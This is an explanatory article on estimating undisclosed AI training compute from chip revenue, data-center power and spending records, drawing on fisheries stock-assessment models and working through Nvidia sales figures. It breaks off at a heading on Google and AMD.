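# Estimating undisclosed AI training compute from chip shipments and energy records

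## What is being estimated, and in what units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train its AI models. Models have tended to become more capable as training compute increased, and lawmakers have begun to use it to decide which models need oversight. Developers rarely publish the number, so outsiders infer it from observable evidence such as chip makers' revenue, the buildings and power supply of data centers, and developers' payments to cloud companies.

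OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a convenient case because it has published more than most. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so to estimate how many operations OpenAI used for training in 2025, one also has to know which chips draw the power, how fast they compute, how much of that speed goes into useful work, and how much of the work is training rather than answering users' questions. Starting from a chip maker's revenue takes more steps, because the chip maker sells to many customers.

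### Chips, capacity and operations

"AI compute" can mean at least four different things, and writers often quote a figure for one as if it described another.

The broadest quantity being estimated is the number of chips sold, commonly measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025.

Installed capacity, the peak computing rate of the chips in place at a given date, is smaller than owned capacity because chips can't run until they are in a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI assumes that this deployment lag lasts between half a quarter and two quarters. Fleets have grown so fast that even a lag this short leaves a large share of chips idle. Google owned roughly 5.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 3.4 million of them were running.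 Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at only 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

Capacity is a stock, measured on a given date, while the operations a fleet of chips performs over a year are a flow. Two developers with the same chips on 31 December can have performed very different amounts of computation that year if one received most of its chips in November.

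A single training run is often only a small part of that flow. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s and reported a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations in its technical paper. By the end of that year Meta had between 500,000 and 800,000 H100-equivalents, so the chips used for the run equaled 2% or 3% of the year-end fleet. Most of the rest were used for other work, including choosing posts and advertisements for Meta's social networks.

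### The units

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two units are easy to mix up because many people write "FLOPS" for both.

Chips differ in speed, so a common unit helps. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the H100's theoretical peak rate for 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53 H100e. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, so two fleets with the same H100e can differ in memory and in the networks that connect their chips, both of which affect how well a fleet trains a large model.

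IT power is the peak electrical power that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and lighting. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power. Its share of the server's power is 1,275 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.14 to cover network switches and other equipment outside the server. A megawatt of IT power can therefore run about 690 H100s.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a whole facility's power or energy to that of its computing equipment. The 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts in total, a ratio of 1.3. This ratio compares peak capacities. Companies usually advertise a ratio based on energy use over a year, which tends to be lower because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. It is easy to confuse facility power with IT power, and the resulting error can be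 sizeable. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, a ratio of 1.3 would bring its IT power down to about 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates a 10% chance that the figure did include cooling.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into useful training operations while a job runs. It is far below 100%, mostly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. To estimate the cost of training runs on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100, Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. For reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, it assumes 5% to 20%. These percentages normally refer to the chip's peak with 16-bit numbers, which is half its 8-bit peak, while H100e counts the 8-bit peak. A run at 25% of the 16-bit peak is therefore at 12.5% of the 8-bit peak, and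 multiplying an H100e figure by the 16-bit percentage gives twice the correct answer.

Training share is the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to training, as opposed to serving users or other work. According to press figures collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, a training share of about 60%. The same calculation gives 79% for MiniMax and 95% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings cover parts of 2025. These are shares of spending, which equal shares of operations only if an operation costs the same in both uses. They also usually count all research and development as training, including failed experiments and small trial models, not just the training of released models.

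### The identity

With those units, any estimate of this kind comes down to one multiplication:

training compute = indicator × capacity per unit of indicator × utilisation × training share × time

The indicator is whatever an outsider can observe, and the conversion factor is the capacity per unit of that indicator. The following calculation for OpenAI assumes that its fleet stayed at its end-2025 size for a full year.

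| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1,900 MW of IT power | OpenAI's own figure |
| Capacity per unit | 916 H100e per MW, or 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s per MW | Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.74 million H100e, divided by 1,900 |
| Utilisation | 25% of the 8-bit peak | Assumption |
| Training share | 50% | Epoch AI's figure for research and development in OpenAI's compute spending |
| Time | 3.15 × 10^7 seconds | One year |
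| Training compute | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP | Product of the above |

The fleet was not that size all year. Epoch AI estimates that it began 2025 at about 384,000 H100e. If it grew at a steady exponential rate, it averaged only about 900,000 over the year, which cuts the answer for 2025 to about 7 × 10^27. Using the year-end fleet size as the year's average would double the estimate. The identity should therefore be a sum over days or months, with each term taking its value for that period.

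The rows of the table are not equally reliable. OpenAI published the indicator, though outsiders have to interpret it. The capacity per megawatt rests on public hardware specifications and a guess about which generations of chip OpenAI rents, and it changes as newer chips replace older ones. Utilisation is an assumption, and raising it from 15% to 35% multiplies the result by 2.3. If OpenAI trained with 16-bit numbers, the result must also be halved. The training share is derived indirectly from accounts. The time is less certain than it looks because chips stand idle during repairs and between jobs. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI puts the average power draw of large AI data centers at 60% to 80% of capacity. The indicator is therefore the best-known term but the furthest from the quantity being estimated, and most of the uncertainty comes from the later terms.

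When the indicator is a year's rental spending, dividing it by the hourly price gives the chip-hours for that year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at an illustrative $2 per H100e-hour would buy about 8 billion H100e-hours. Multiplying that total by the length of the year would count time twice. Chip sales can't be converted to a year's computing in the same way, because chips bought in one year keep running in the next.

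### What developers disclose

Developers' public statements are much more useful for the top of the table than for the middle. The fullest recent disclosure is Anthropic's IPO prospectus of October 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that compute cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, with most of it going to research and development and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. The second quarter alone cost $5.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Spending is growing so fast that a figure two quarters old is badly out of date. By the third quarter, spending on compute and infrastructure had reached nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x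 per year*.

Dollar figures are also hard to convert into compute for Anthropic, because it runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, which differ in price and speed. Announcements of future supply are even less useful. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it had signed for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity to come online from 2027, which gives only a rough amount and date.

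The AI laboratories' share of compute is harder to estimate at Google and Meta, because both companies use the same chips for many other purposes. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute in 2025 served its cloud business, but it did not give the total, and some of the cloud half runs Google's own Gemini models. Meta gives no hard numbers on how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its recommendation systems, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of the split "vibe-sy".

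Documents about AI models are a weak source on training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Xiong, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), scores developers out of 100 on what they publish, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about it. This trend makes estimation harder, because estimators need an occasional trusted figure to set their conversion factors. On present evidence, they are more likely to find one in a securities filing than in a technical report.

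### Rules that turn on a compute figure

The best-known threshold is in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce risks, but can try to rebut the presumption. The Act's recitals count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release toward the cumulative total, as well as the main training run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning.

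Both thresholds measure compute used over time, and both apply to a single model, so an estimate of a company's total capacity is only loosely related to them. With half of its end-2025 fleet training at 25% utilisation, OpenAI would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six and a half hours. The estimate shows that OpenAI could cross that threshold whenever it liked, but it doesn't show which of its models did.

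President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one threshold of each sort. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners also had to report any closely networked cluster in a single data center with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The second threshold is a stock, equal to about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate, which would draw about 73 megawatts of IT power. An outsider with satellite images and permit records has a fair chance of checking whether a cluster exceeds it.

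Draft treaties set much lower thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100e. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 23 kilowatts and is far too small to detect in any estimate built from national chip sales or regional electricity use.

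### Who makes the estimates

Researchers produce most of the public estimates. Epoch AI built its data center database for "the public, researchers, policymakers, and investors", and these readers want different things from the same numbers. A researcher studying how capability grows with compute can tolerate an error of a factor of two if it stays about the same from year to year.

Investors care about capacity because it limits revenue. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, projected Anthropic's capacity from its contracts and from a conference call by the chip maker Broadcom, which pointed to demand of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. A key variable in the forecast is the percentage of compute that Anthropic "monetized". This is roughly the share not used for training, since chips used for training bring in no revenue that quarter.

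Officials who enforce export controls start from chips sold. They want to know how much computing capacity has reached a country that was not supposed to have it, so the share used for training hardly matters to them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute suits regulation because it is detectable and easy to measure, report and verify. The claim about measurement is right for anyone with the developer's logs. For outsiders, it holds fairly well for the number of chips but much less well for the operations used in training, for the reasons in the table.

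Treaty verifiers would face the hardest version of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides their task in two: confirming that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and confirming that no large undeclared use, meaning thousands of chips for several months, exists in known or hidden data centers. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 25% of their 8-bit peak would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, while drawing slightly more than 7 megawatts. That is 0.4% of the power OpenAI reported for the end of 2025, and much smaller than the rounding error in its published figure. A verifier must also allow for a developer who wants the estimate to be wrong and knows which terms outsiders have to assume. The paper therefore treats satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger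 methods, such as security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblowers.

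## Inferring a hidden stock from an index whose meaning changes

Fisheries scientists have worked on the same kind of problem for decades. They can't count the fish in the sea, so they track an index that should rise and fall with the number of fish, usually the catch from a standard amount of fishing, such as one boat's work for a day. If boats bring home half as much per day as they did ten years ago, there are probably fewer fish. The inference goes wrong when the boats change. A crew with sonar finds fish that earlier crews would have missed, so the daily catch can hold steady while the stock shrinks.

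The electrical power of a company's data centers is also an index. It rises with the number of chips, but newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so the same number of megawatts indicates more compute than it did a year earlier.

### The index equation

The basic equation is

index = q × population

Fisheries scientists call q the catchability, meaning the fraction of the stock that one unit of fishing effort catches. For AI chips, let the index be megawatts of IT power and the population be installed capacity in H100e. Then q is the number of megawatts that one H100e needs. In a fleet that contains only H100s, which need 1,453 watts each, q is 0.00145. Turning the equation round gives

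population = index × 1/q

so the conversion factor is 1/q, here about 690 H100e per megawatt. When the conversion factor rises, q falls.

Sonar raises q in fisheries because each day's fishing takes a larger fraction of the stock, while better chips lower q for compute because each H100e needs less power. An analyst who holds q constant will therefore tend to overestimate the fish stock and underestimate compute.

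The population has an equation of its own, which is simple bookkeeping:

next stock = stock + deliveries − retirements

For fish, births take the place of deliveries, and deaths, including the catch, take the place of retirements.

Both equations are easier to handle as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Write y for the log of the index, n for the log of the stock and k for the log of q. Then, for year t,

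y(t) = n(t) + k(t) + e(t)

n(t+1) = n(t) + g(t)

k(t+1) = k(t) + d(t)

Here e is the error in the reading, g is the growth of the stock and d is the drift in catchability. The bookkeeping gives g as the log of 1 + (deliveries − retirements) / stock. This is a state-space model, which has equations for how hidden quantities change and another for how they produce the observations. To fit one, a statistician also has to specify how much g, d and e vary at random. Such a model can separate errors in the readings from real changes. If a reading jumps and the next one falls back, the jump was probably an error, but if later readings stay high, something real has changed.

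### Growth and drift look the same

That something could be the stock or it could be q, and the readings can't show which. The proof takes two lines. Leave out the error e and pick any number b. Then

y(t) = n(t) + k(t) = [n(t) + b × t] + [k(t) − b × t]

so a stock that grows by b more each year, with a catchability that drifts by b less, produces exactly the same readings.

The readings therefore determine only the sum g + d. In statistical terms, the sum is identifiable, meaning that enough data could determine it, but growth and drift separately are not. A longer series or a more accurate meter doesn't help, because the proof holds for any number of readings and already assumes a perfect meter.

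Suppose a company's IT power is 100, 150 and 225 MW in three successive years, and a trusted chip count gives a conversion factor of 700 H100e per MW for the first year.

| Year | Reading | Stock if the factor stays at 700 | Stock if the factor grows 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 70,000 H100e | 70,000 H100e |
| 2 | 150 MW | 105,000 H100e | 136,500 H100e |
| 3 | 225 MW | 158,000 H100e | 266,000 H100e |

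Both columns fit the readings perfectly, but they differ by a factor of 1.7 after two years of drift and would differ by a factor of 3.7 after five.

Drift of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the factor for OpenAI's fleet rose from about 640 to 916 H100e per MW during 2025. Using the earlier factor at the end of the year would have put the fleet at 1.2 million H100e instead of roughly 1.7 million.

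Ecologists have a formal test for whether data can separate a model's unknown parameters. *Improving inference for nonlinear state‐space models of animal population dynamics* (Polansky, Newman and Mitchell, 2020) applies it to the delta smelt, a small fish of the San Francisco estuary, for which two of the four surveys catch an unknown fraction of the fish. The first step is to write the expected value and variance of each observation as a formula in the parameters. The derivatives of these formulas form a matrix with one column for each parameter. If some columns are not independent of the others, the data can't separate all the parameters. The simplest version of the smelt model had six parameters for the average behavior of the population and the surveys, but the data could determine only four combinations of them, and only one parameter on its own.

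The same test applies to power readings with steady growth and steady drift. The expected log reading in year t is n(0) + k(0) + (g + d) × t, which has four unknowns. The derivatives with respect to n(0) and k(0) are both 1, and those with respect to g and d are both t, so only two of the four columns of derivatives are independent. The readings therefore can't determine the stock's starting level or its growth, which is why the example needed a trusted chip count in the first year. Such a count, called an anchor, fixes q at one date but doesn't determine the later drift.

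A Bayesian estimate, which combines the readings with a prior distribution for each unknown, still gives an answer. The readings determine the sum g + d, and the priors determine how it is split. If the sum differs from what the priors predicted, more of the difference is assigned to the quantity with the wider prior. This can work well when the priors rest on good evidence, but when they don't, further readings won't correct them.

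### What each remedy assumes

Every remedy uses information from outside the readings. The simplest is to assume that q hasn't changed since the last anchor. Ecologists tested that assumption in 2020 by simulating 20 years of hunting records for a herd of 1,000 animals, with a natural growth rate of 21% a year taken from Japanese sika deer. They then estimated the herd's size, assuming that the number of animals shot each year was proportional to the number alive. That holds only if hunting effort is constant, so they tried seven patterns of effort and simulated each 100 times.

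When effort rose moderately over the 20 years, the average estimate of the initial herd was 51 animals instead of 1,000, and when it rose steeply, the average was 7. In some patterns, the estimates were only about half the true number even though the correlation between the index (the harvest) and the true population was above 0.9.

The result for constant effort is more surprising, because the assumption was correct but only 10% of the runs were identifiable. In the others, the calculation did not converge or the estimate rose toward the ecologists' ceiling of 10,000 animals. When effort is constant, the trend in the harvest contains no information that could separate the herd's growth from the hunters' success rate, so the estimate depends on random scatter around the trend. The ecologists also fitted a model that included the actual effort in each year. It gave reasonable estimates under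 all seven patterns, and although ignoring variation in q had made the estimates worse, this model's estimates became more precise as effort varied more.

An estimator who expects drift can assume a trend instead. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, does this for chips. It splits the roughly 2.2-fold yearly growth of the world's AI compute into a 1.35-fold improvement in chip efficiency and a 1.65-fold increase in chip production. The assumed rate can change an estimate a good deal even over short periods. In the example of the three readings, the last stock would be 227,000 H100e if the factor grew 1.2-fold a year and 309,000 if it grew 1.4-fold.

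The closest fisheries parallel is a study of skipjack tuna off Japan, *Estimating fish stock biomass using a Bayesian state-space model* (Nishimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fitted models to 48 years of catch and effort records from pole-and-line boats. Over that time, crews adopted sonar and bird radar, which finds the flocks that gather above tuna. The researchers tried holding q constant, letting it grow exponentially, and having it follow an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The exponential version never converged to a stable answer. Their preferred population model estimated the stock in the latest year at 797,000 tonnes with constant q, but only 277,000 tonnes with the S-shaped curve, in which q rose more than threefold.

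The two assumptions explained past catches about equally well, and their scores on held-out years differed by at most 0.04, so fit to the data gave no reason to prefer either estimate. The support for the S-shaped curve came from outside the catch records, mainly from industry interviews about when crews adopted the equipment, and the researchers still had to set the curve's midpoint, which they placed at 1996 for simplicity. The 95% interval around the lower estimate ran from 112,000 to 1,119,000 tonnes, which includes the higher estimate. Nishimoto and colleagues' claim that their method resolves the confounding of stock and catchability seems too strong, since the decline they report depends on a curve they chose beforehand. Their warning that the narrow interval from a constant-catchability model gives false confidence is better supported.

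We can estimate the drift instead of assuming it by using a covariate, a measured quantity that explains part of the change, as hunting effort did for the deer. For compute, an obvious candidate is the mix of chip generations in a fleet. Let x(t) measure how modern the mix is, and let log q = k(0) + β × x(t), where β is unknown. If x rises along a straight line, its effect looks just like steady growth in the stock, and the problem remains. If x moves in steps, as when a company fills a new building with a new generation of chips, we can estimate β from the readings, provided the stock's growth doesn't move in the same steps. That condition is doubtful, because companies tend to buy more chips just when a better one comes out.

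Polansky and colleagues found that every parameter in the smelt model was identifiable once they had covariates for survival at two or more life stages. This is partly because survival can't exceed 100%. As conditions improve, survival flattens out toward that limit, and the point where it flattens shows how high survival is, separately from the fraction of fish that a survey catches. The growth of a chip fleet has no such ceiling, so a covariate can help estimate the drift in q but not its level, which still requires an anchor.

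### Letting q wander

When the cause of the drift is unknown, a common choice is to model log q as a random walk, in which each year's value equals the previous year's plus a random step. The typical step size determines how far q can drift. The estimate of the stock then becomes less certain with every year since the last anchor, as it should. With a typical step of 15%, the 90% interval four years after an anchor spans a factor of 1.6 in either direction. But a plain random walk is equally likely to go up or down, while chips mostly improve. If q grew 1.3-fold a year, it would grow 2.9-fold over those four years, far outside the interval. A random walk for AI chips therefore also needs an assumed average drift, which brings back the difficulty of choosing a trend.

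Kim, Sibanda and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing data-limited assessments with random effects*, let q vary from year to year when assessing chub mackerel in Korean waters. The catch per haul in that fishery has risen since 1985 for reasons that nobody understands well. Earlier assessments assumed that q was constant and so treated the rise as growth in the stock, while the government set catch quotas for it. Kim and colleagues build on simulations by Wilberg and Bence in 2006 and a later review by Wilberg and colleagues, which compared ways of modeling a changing q. In their reading, this work suggests that a flexible q improves assessments and reduces "retrospective patterns", in which new years of data repeatedly shift past estimates in the same direction. Estimators of AI compute could watch for the same pattern. If each new disclosure makes them revise their earlier figures upward, they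 have probably underestimated the drift.

State-space models are flexible, but they can have trouble separating measurement error from real change. They often attribute all the scatter in the readings to one and none to the other. Polansky and colleagues had this problem with the smelt, where their estimate of the random variation in the population was implausibly close to zero. Their simulations showed that it was better to measure each survey's error separately and enter it in the model as a known value. Kim and colleagues, who had no such measurements, added a penalty that keeps the estimated measurement error away from zero. In their simulations, this method estimated both kinds of variation with little bias.

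Measured errors would help with power data too, because an electricity meter's accuracy is easy to establish, but they would only help separate noise from lasting change. If the stock and q both follow random walks, a single series of readings shows only the combined size of their steps, not how much each contributes. Kim and colleagues could go further because, besides an index, they had catch records from 1950 and measurements of the lengths of landed fish. They also fixed the natural death rate at a value from other research and assumed that the stock was almost unfished in 1950. An outsider with only a company's power readings has no comparable information.

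### Several indices

A second index adds an equation, but it usually adds an unknown drift as well. Suppose a company's power grows 1.5-fold in a year while its spending on compute doubles. The growth factor for compute per megawatt is then 1.33 times the one for compute per dollar, but neither factor is known. The stock doubled if compute per dollar stayed flat, but it grew 2.4-fold if compute per dollar rose 1.2-fold.

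The ambiguity disappears if the estimator can trust one of the two factors. In the smelt study, two of the four surveys gave unbiased counts. Averaging several untrusted indices also helps if their drifts are independent, because errors in different directions partly cancel. For AI chips, the drifts are mostly not independent. A new generation of chips tends to deliver more compute per megawatt and per dollar, so an estimator who underestimates these gains will get too low a figure from both energy and spending, and the agreement between the two will make the answer look more reliable than it is.

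### A known addition or removal

The most direct way to measure q is to watch the index while the stock changes by a known amount. Fisheries scientists call this the index-removal method. They survey the stock, record how many animals the fishery takes, and survey again. If I₁ and I₂ are the two survey readings and R is the number removed, then

q = (I₁ − I₂) / R

and dividing I₁ by q gives the original population. With chips the natural event is an addition. Suppose that a company brings a known 100,000 H100e online and its metered load rises by 150 MW, from 300 to 450. Then q is 0.0015 MW per H100e, and the conversion factor is 667 H100e per MW. Applied to the whole load, it puts the fleet at 200,000 H100e before the addition and 300,000 after.

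This calculation takes q from the same meter as the index. If the meter includes cooling, or if the chips typically run at less than full power, the 150 MW already reflects those effects, so the estimator doesn't need a separate figure for either, though the calculation still makes other assumptions.

One assumption is that no other load on the meter changed. If other load can vary by 20 MW between readings, the new chips account for a rise of 130 to 170 MW, and the factor ranges from 770 to 590. Large additions of chips therefore give a more precise factor than small ones.

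The method also assumes that old and new chips have the same q, which is usually false for AI hardware. The figure of 667 H100e per MW describes the new chips. If the old ones provide only 500 H100e per MW, the first 300 MW supports 150,000 H100e and the total is 250,000 instead of 300,000. A known retirement of old chips would give their H100e per MW, so an estimator who can observe both an addition and a retirement can make a much better estimate.

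Finally, the stock must be closed, meaning that no other chips arrive or leave between the readings. Suppose the company switched on another 20,000 H100e that it didn't declare. The true factor is then 120,000 / 150 = 800, but the estimator still calculates 667 and puts the final fleet at 300,000 H100e instead of 360,000. The estimator attributes the hidden chips' power use to the declared chips, which makes the declared chips seem to use more power than they do and lowers the estimate for everything else on the meter.

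Ihde (2006), in *Development of generalized index-removal models, with particular attention to catchability issues*, explains that scientists have seldom used the index-removal method because it depends so heavily on constant catchability (q). Ihde extended it to several years of data and applied it to two populations of southern rock lobster. A model with a single q gave reasonable estimates for one population, but the other needed a model in which q differed between the surveys before and after the fishing season. A standard statistical test favored the simpler model even where the constant-q assumption seemed to fail, much as the fit statistics for the Japanese tuna didn't distinguish between versions of q.

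Ihde also tested the assumption at sea by placing a large lobster in some of the traps. In summer, traps with a large female caught significantly fewer small lobsters than empty traps or traps with a large male. In spring, Ihde found no such difference. The catchability of small lobsters therefore depended on which other lobsters were present. Data centers could show a similar effect. When a company opens a new cluster, it may move work there from its older chips, which then draw less power. Metered power then rises by less than the new chips consume, and the estimated compute per megawatt comes out too high.

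### How chips differ from fish

The biggest difference from fisheries is that chip designers keep count of the chips made, while fisheries scientists have no register of births. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the following Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Where companies publish no counts, Epoch AI estimates them from revenue and prices. These records supply the deliveries in the population equation, which can help distinguish growth in the stock from drift in the factor. In the example of the three readings, a constant factor implies that the company added about 52,500 H100e in the last year, net of retirements. A factor that grows 1.3-fold implies about 130,000, a difference large enough that even a rough delivery record could show which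 is right.

Such records are much better for estimating the world's total compute than one developer's. Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPU chips, sells custom AI chips to several customers and doesn't disclose the exact split. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from analysts' figures on how much each large cloud company buys and adjusts them by judgment. The cloud companies then rent chips to developers. Deliveries to any one laboratory are therefore known only loosely, which makes estimating its compute more like estimating a fish stock again.

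Hardware documents also narrow the possible values of q. Manufacturers publish the speed and power of each chip, and a fleet's average efficiency must lie between those of its least and most efficient chips. Release dates narrow q further, since no fleet could have had the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell chips before the first ones shipped in late 2024. Fisheries scientists rarely know the effect of sonar on q this well, but the tuna model includes biological limits on how fast the stock can grow and how large it can become. These limits rule out many combinations of growth and drift. A chip fleet has no natural growth rate and can double in a quarter if its owner has the money, chips and power.

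Deliberate falsification is the difference that matters most to a treaty verifier. A state-space model treats the error e as random, so that it averages out over many readings, but an owner who falsifies records chooses the error. Suppose that a company's meters read 100, 195 and 380 MW over three years and that it reports 100, 150 and 225. At 700 H100e per MW, its true fleet in the third year is 266,000 H100e, while the reported readings imply 158,000. The false series grows by a steady 50% a year, and no statistical test on it could expose the lie, because the readings alone don't determine how fast the fleet grew. Only evidence that the company doesn't control, such as a supplier's sales record or an independent meter, could expose it.

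### How analysts estimate AI compute now

No published work appears to fit a state-space model with a changing q to AI compute. Current estimates use Monte Carlo simulations with assumed conversion factors. The analyst assigns a range to each uncertain quantity, such as the price of a chip or the compute per megawatt, then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes such a model for each leading developer and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as a 90% interval. Epoch AI bases the ranges on evidence where it can, but says there is "some guesswork involved".

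If an analyst took the two factors for the third year of the example, 700 and 1,183 H100e per MW, as the ends of a 90% range, a Monte Carlo conversion of 225 MW would give a central estimate of about 205,000 H100e and an interval from 158,000 to 266,000. That interval reflects what the analyst believes about the factor, but the readings do not narrow the factor's range, because the calculation runs only from assumptions to answer. In a state-space model, a delivery record or a later anchor would also update the estimate of q, and so revise the figures for every other date.

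Estimates of growth are especially sensitive to how the analyst draws the factor. Drawing a new factor independently for each year treats the errors in different years as unrelated, which overstates the uncertainty in growth. If the analyst uses one draw for all years, the error cancels and the uncertainty is understated, because the calculation leaves out drift. The actual uncertainty is usually between the two, and a state-space model represents the drift explicitly as random variation in d.

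Forecasters face the same choice of assumptions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which predicts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2028, needs a growth rate for the world's stock of AI compute. Its two sources give noticeably different rates, so it weights them subjectively. It also needs the share of compute that goes to the year's largest model. That share ranged from 10% to 46% in recent years, so the paper samples from a wider range, 5% to 50%. Much of this is based on only six data points.

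Nobody has fitted the fuller model, perhaps because the data are so thin. OpenAI has published three year-end figures for power, and the simplest version of the model has four unknowns even without an error term. A fit to those figures alone would mostly return its priors. The model would become more useful with more anchors, which analysts already use informally. Epoch AI once found a bug in its Nvidia calculation that had made chip prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended, and so made the estimated number of chips too low. The corrected estimate included more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently said it shipped. Epoch AI then raised its assumed prices slightly, which left the total almost where it had been. The adjustment was reasonable, since a company's own count is better evidence than a press report of a price. But the match between the estimate and Nvidia's count no longer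 tests the method, because Epoch AI used the count to set the prices.

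## From chip revenue to installed computing capacity

For most chips, the deliveries in the population equation are estimated from revenue and prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out this calculation for Nvidia, Google and AMD. Nvidia discloses the most, so estimates of its deliveries need the fewest assumptions.

### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reports revenue for its data center division every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the next fiscal year. A little of the compute revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of it as hardware.

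The next step is to divide the hardware revenue among chip generations. Nvidia does not regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives say a good deal about it on earnings calls.

Prices are harder to find because large customers negotiate their own, and Nvidia's last list price for a flagship AI product may date from 2020. The method also needs Nvidia's compute revenue per chip, which differs from the price of a server. The GB200, for example, is mostly sold in racks of 72 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while analysts at the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue or goes to other companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI chose a range of $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, then extended it to $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls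 "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

Huang gave a better clue for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, when he put the revenue from the 4 million shipped at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to those chips, so it set a somewhat higher range for 2024, at $25,000 to $32,000 per chip.

The quarter that ended on 26 January 2025 is a convenient example because it was the first with large sales of Blackwell chips and Nvidia disclosed the revenue from them, $11 billion. That was about 33% of the total of about $33 billion. The H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, made up about 13% over this period. The table below assigns the rest to Hopper and counts 97% of revenue as hardware.

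| Chip | Hardware revenue | Revenue per chip | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Capacity sold (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | $10.7 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 255,000–324,000 | 2.53 | 645,000–820,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $17.5 billion | $25,000–32,000 | 547,000–700,000 | 1 | 547,000–700,000 |
| H20 | $4.2 billion | $10,000–15,000 | 280,000–420,000 | 0.15 | 42,000–63,000 |

The ranges for chips sold come entirely from the price ranges. Dividing $10.7 billion by $42,000 gives 255,000 Blackwell chips, and dividing it by $33,000 gives 324,000. The geometric mean of the two prices, about $37,200, gives 288,000.

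Nvidia's fiscal quarters straddle calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each quarter's sales evenly over its days. Of the 91 days in this fiscal quarter, 65 fell in 2024, which puts about 206,000 of the 288,000 Blackwell chips in the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI's published estimate is 201,198, with a 90% interval from 172,000 to 235,000. Both figures are probably too high, because Nvidia was still increasing Blackwell production and presumably sold more of the chips in January than in November.

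### Google and AMD

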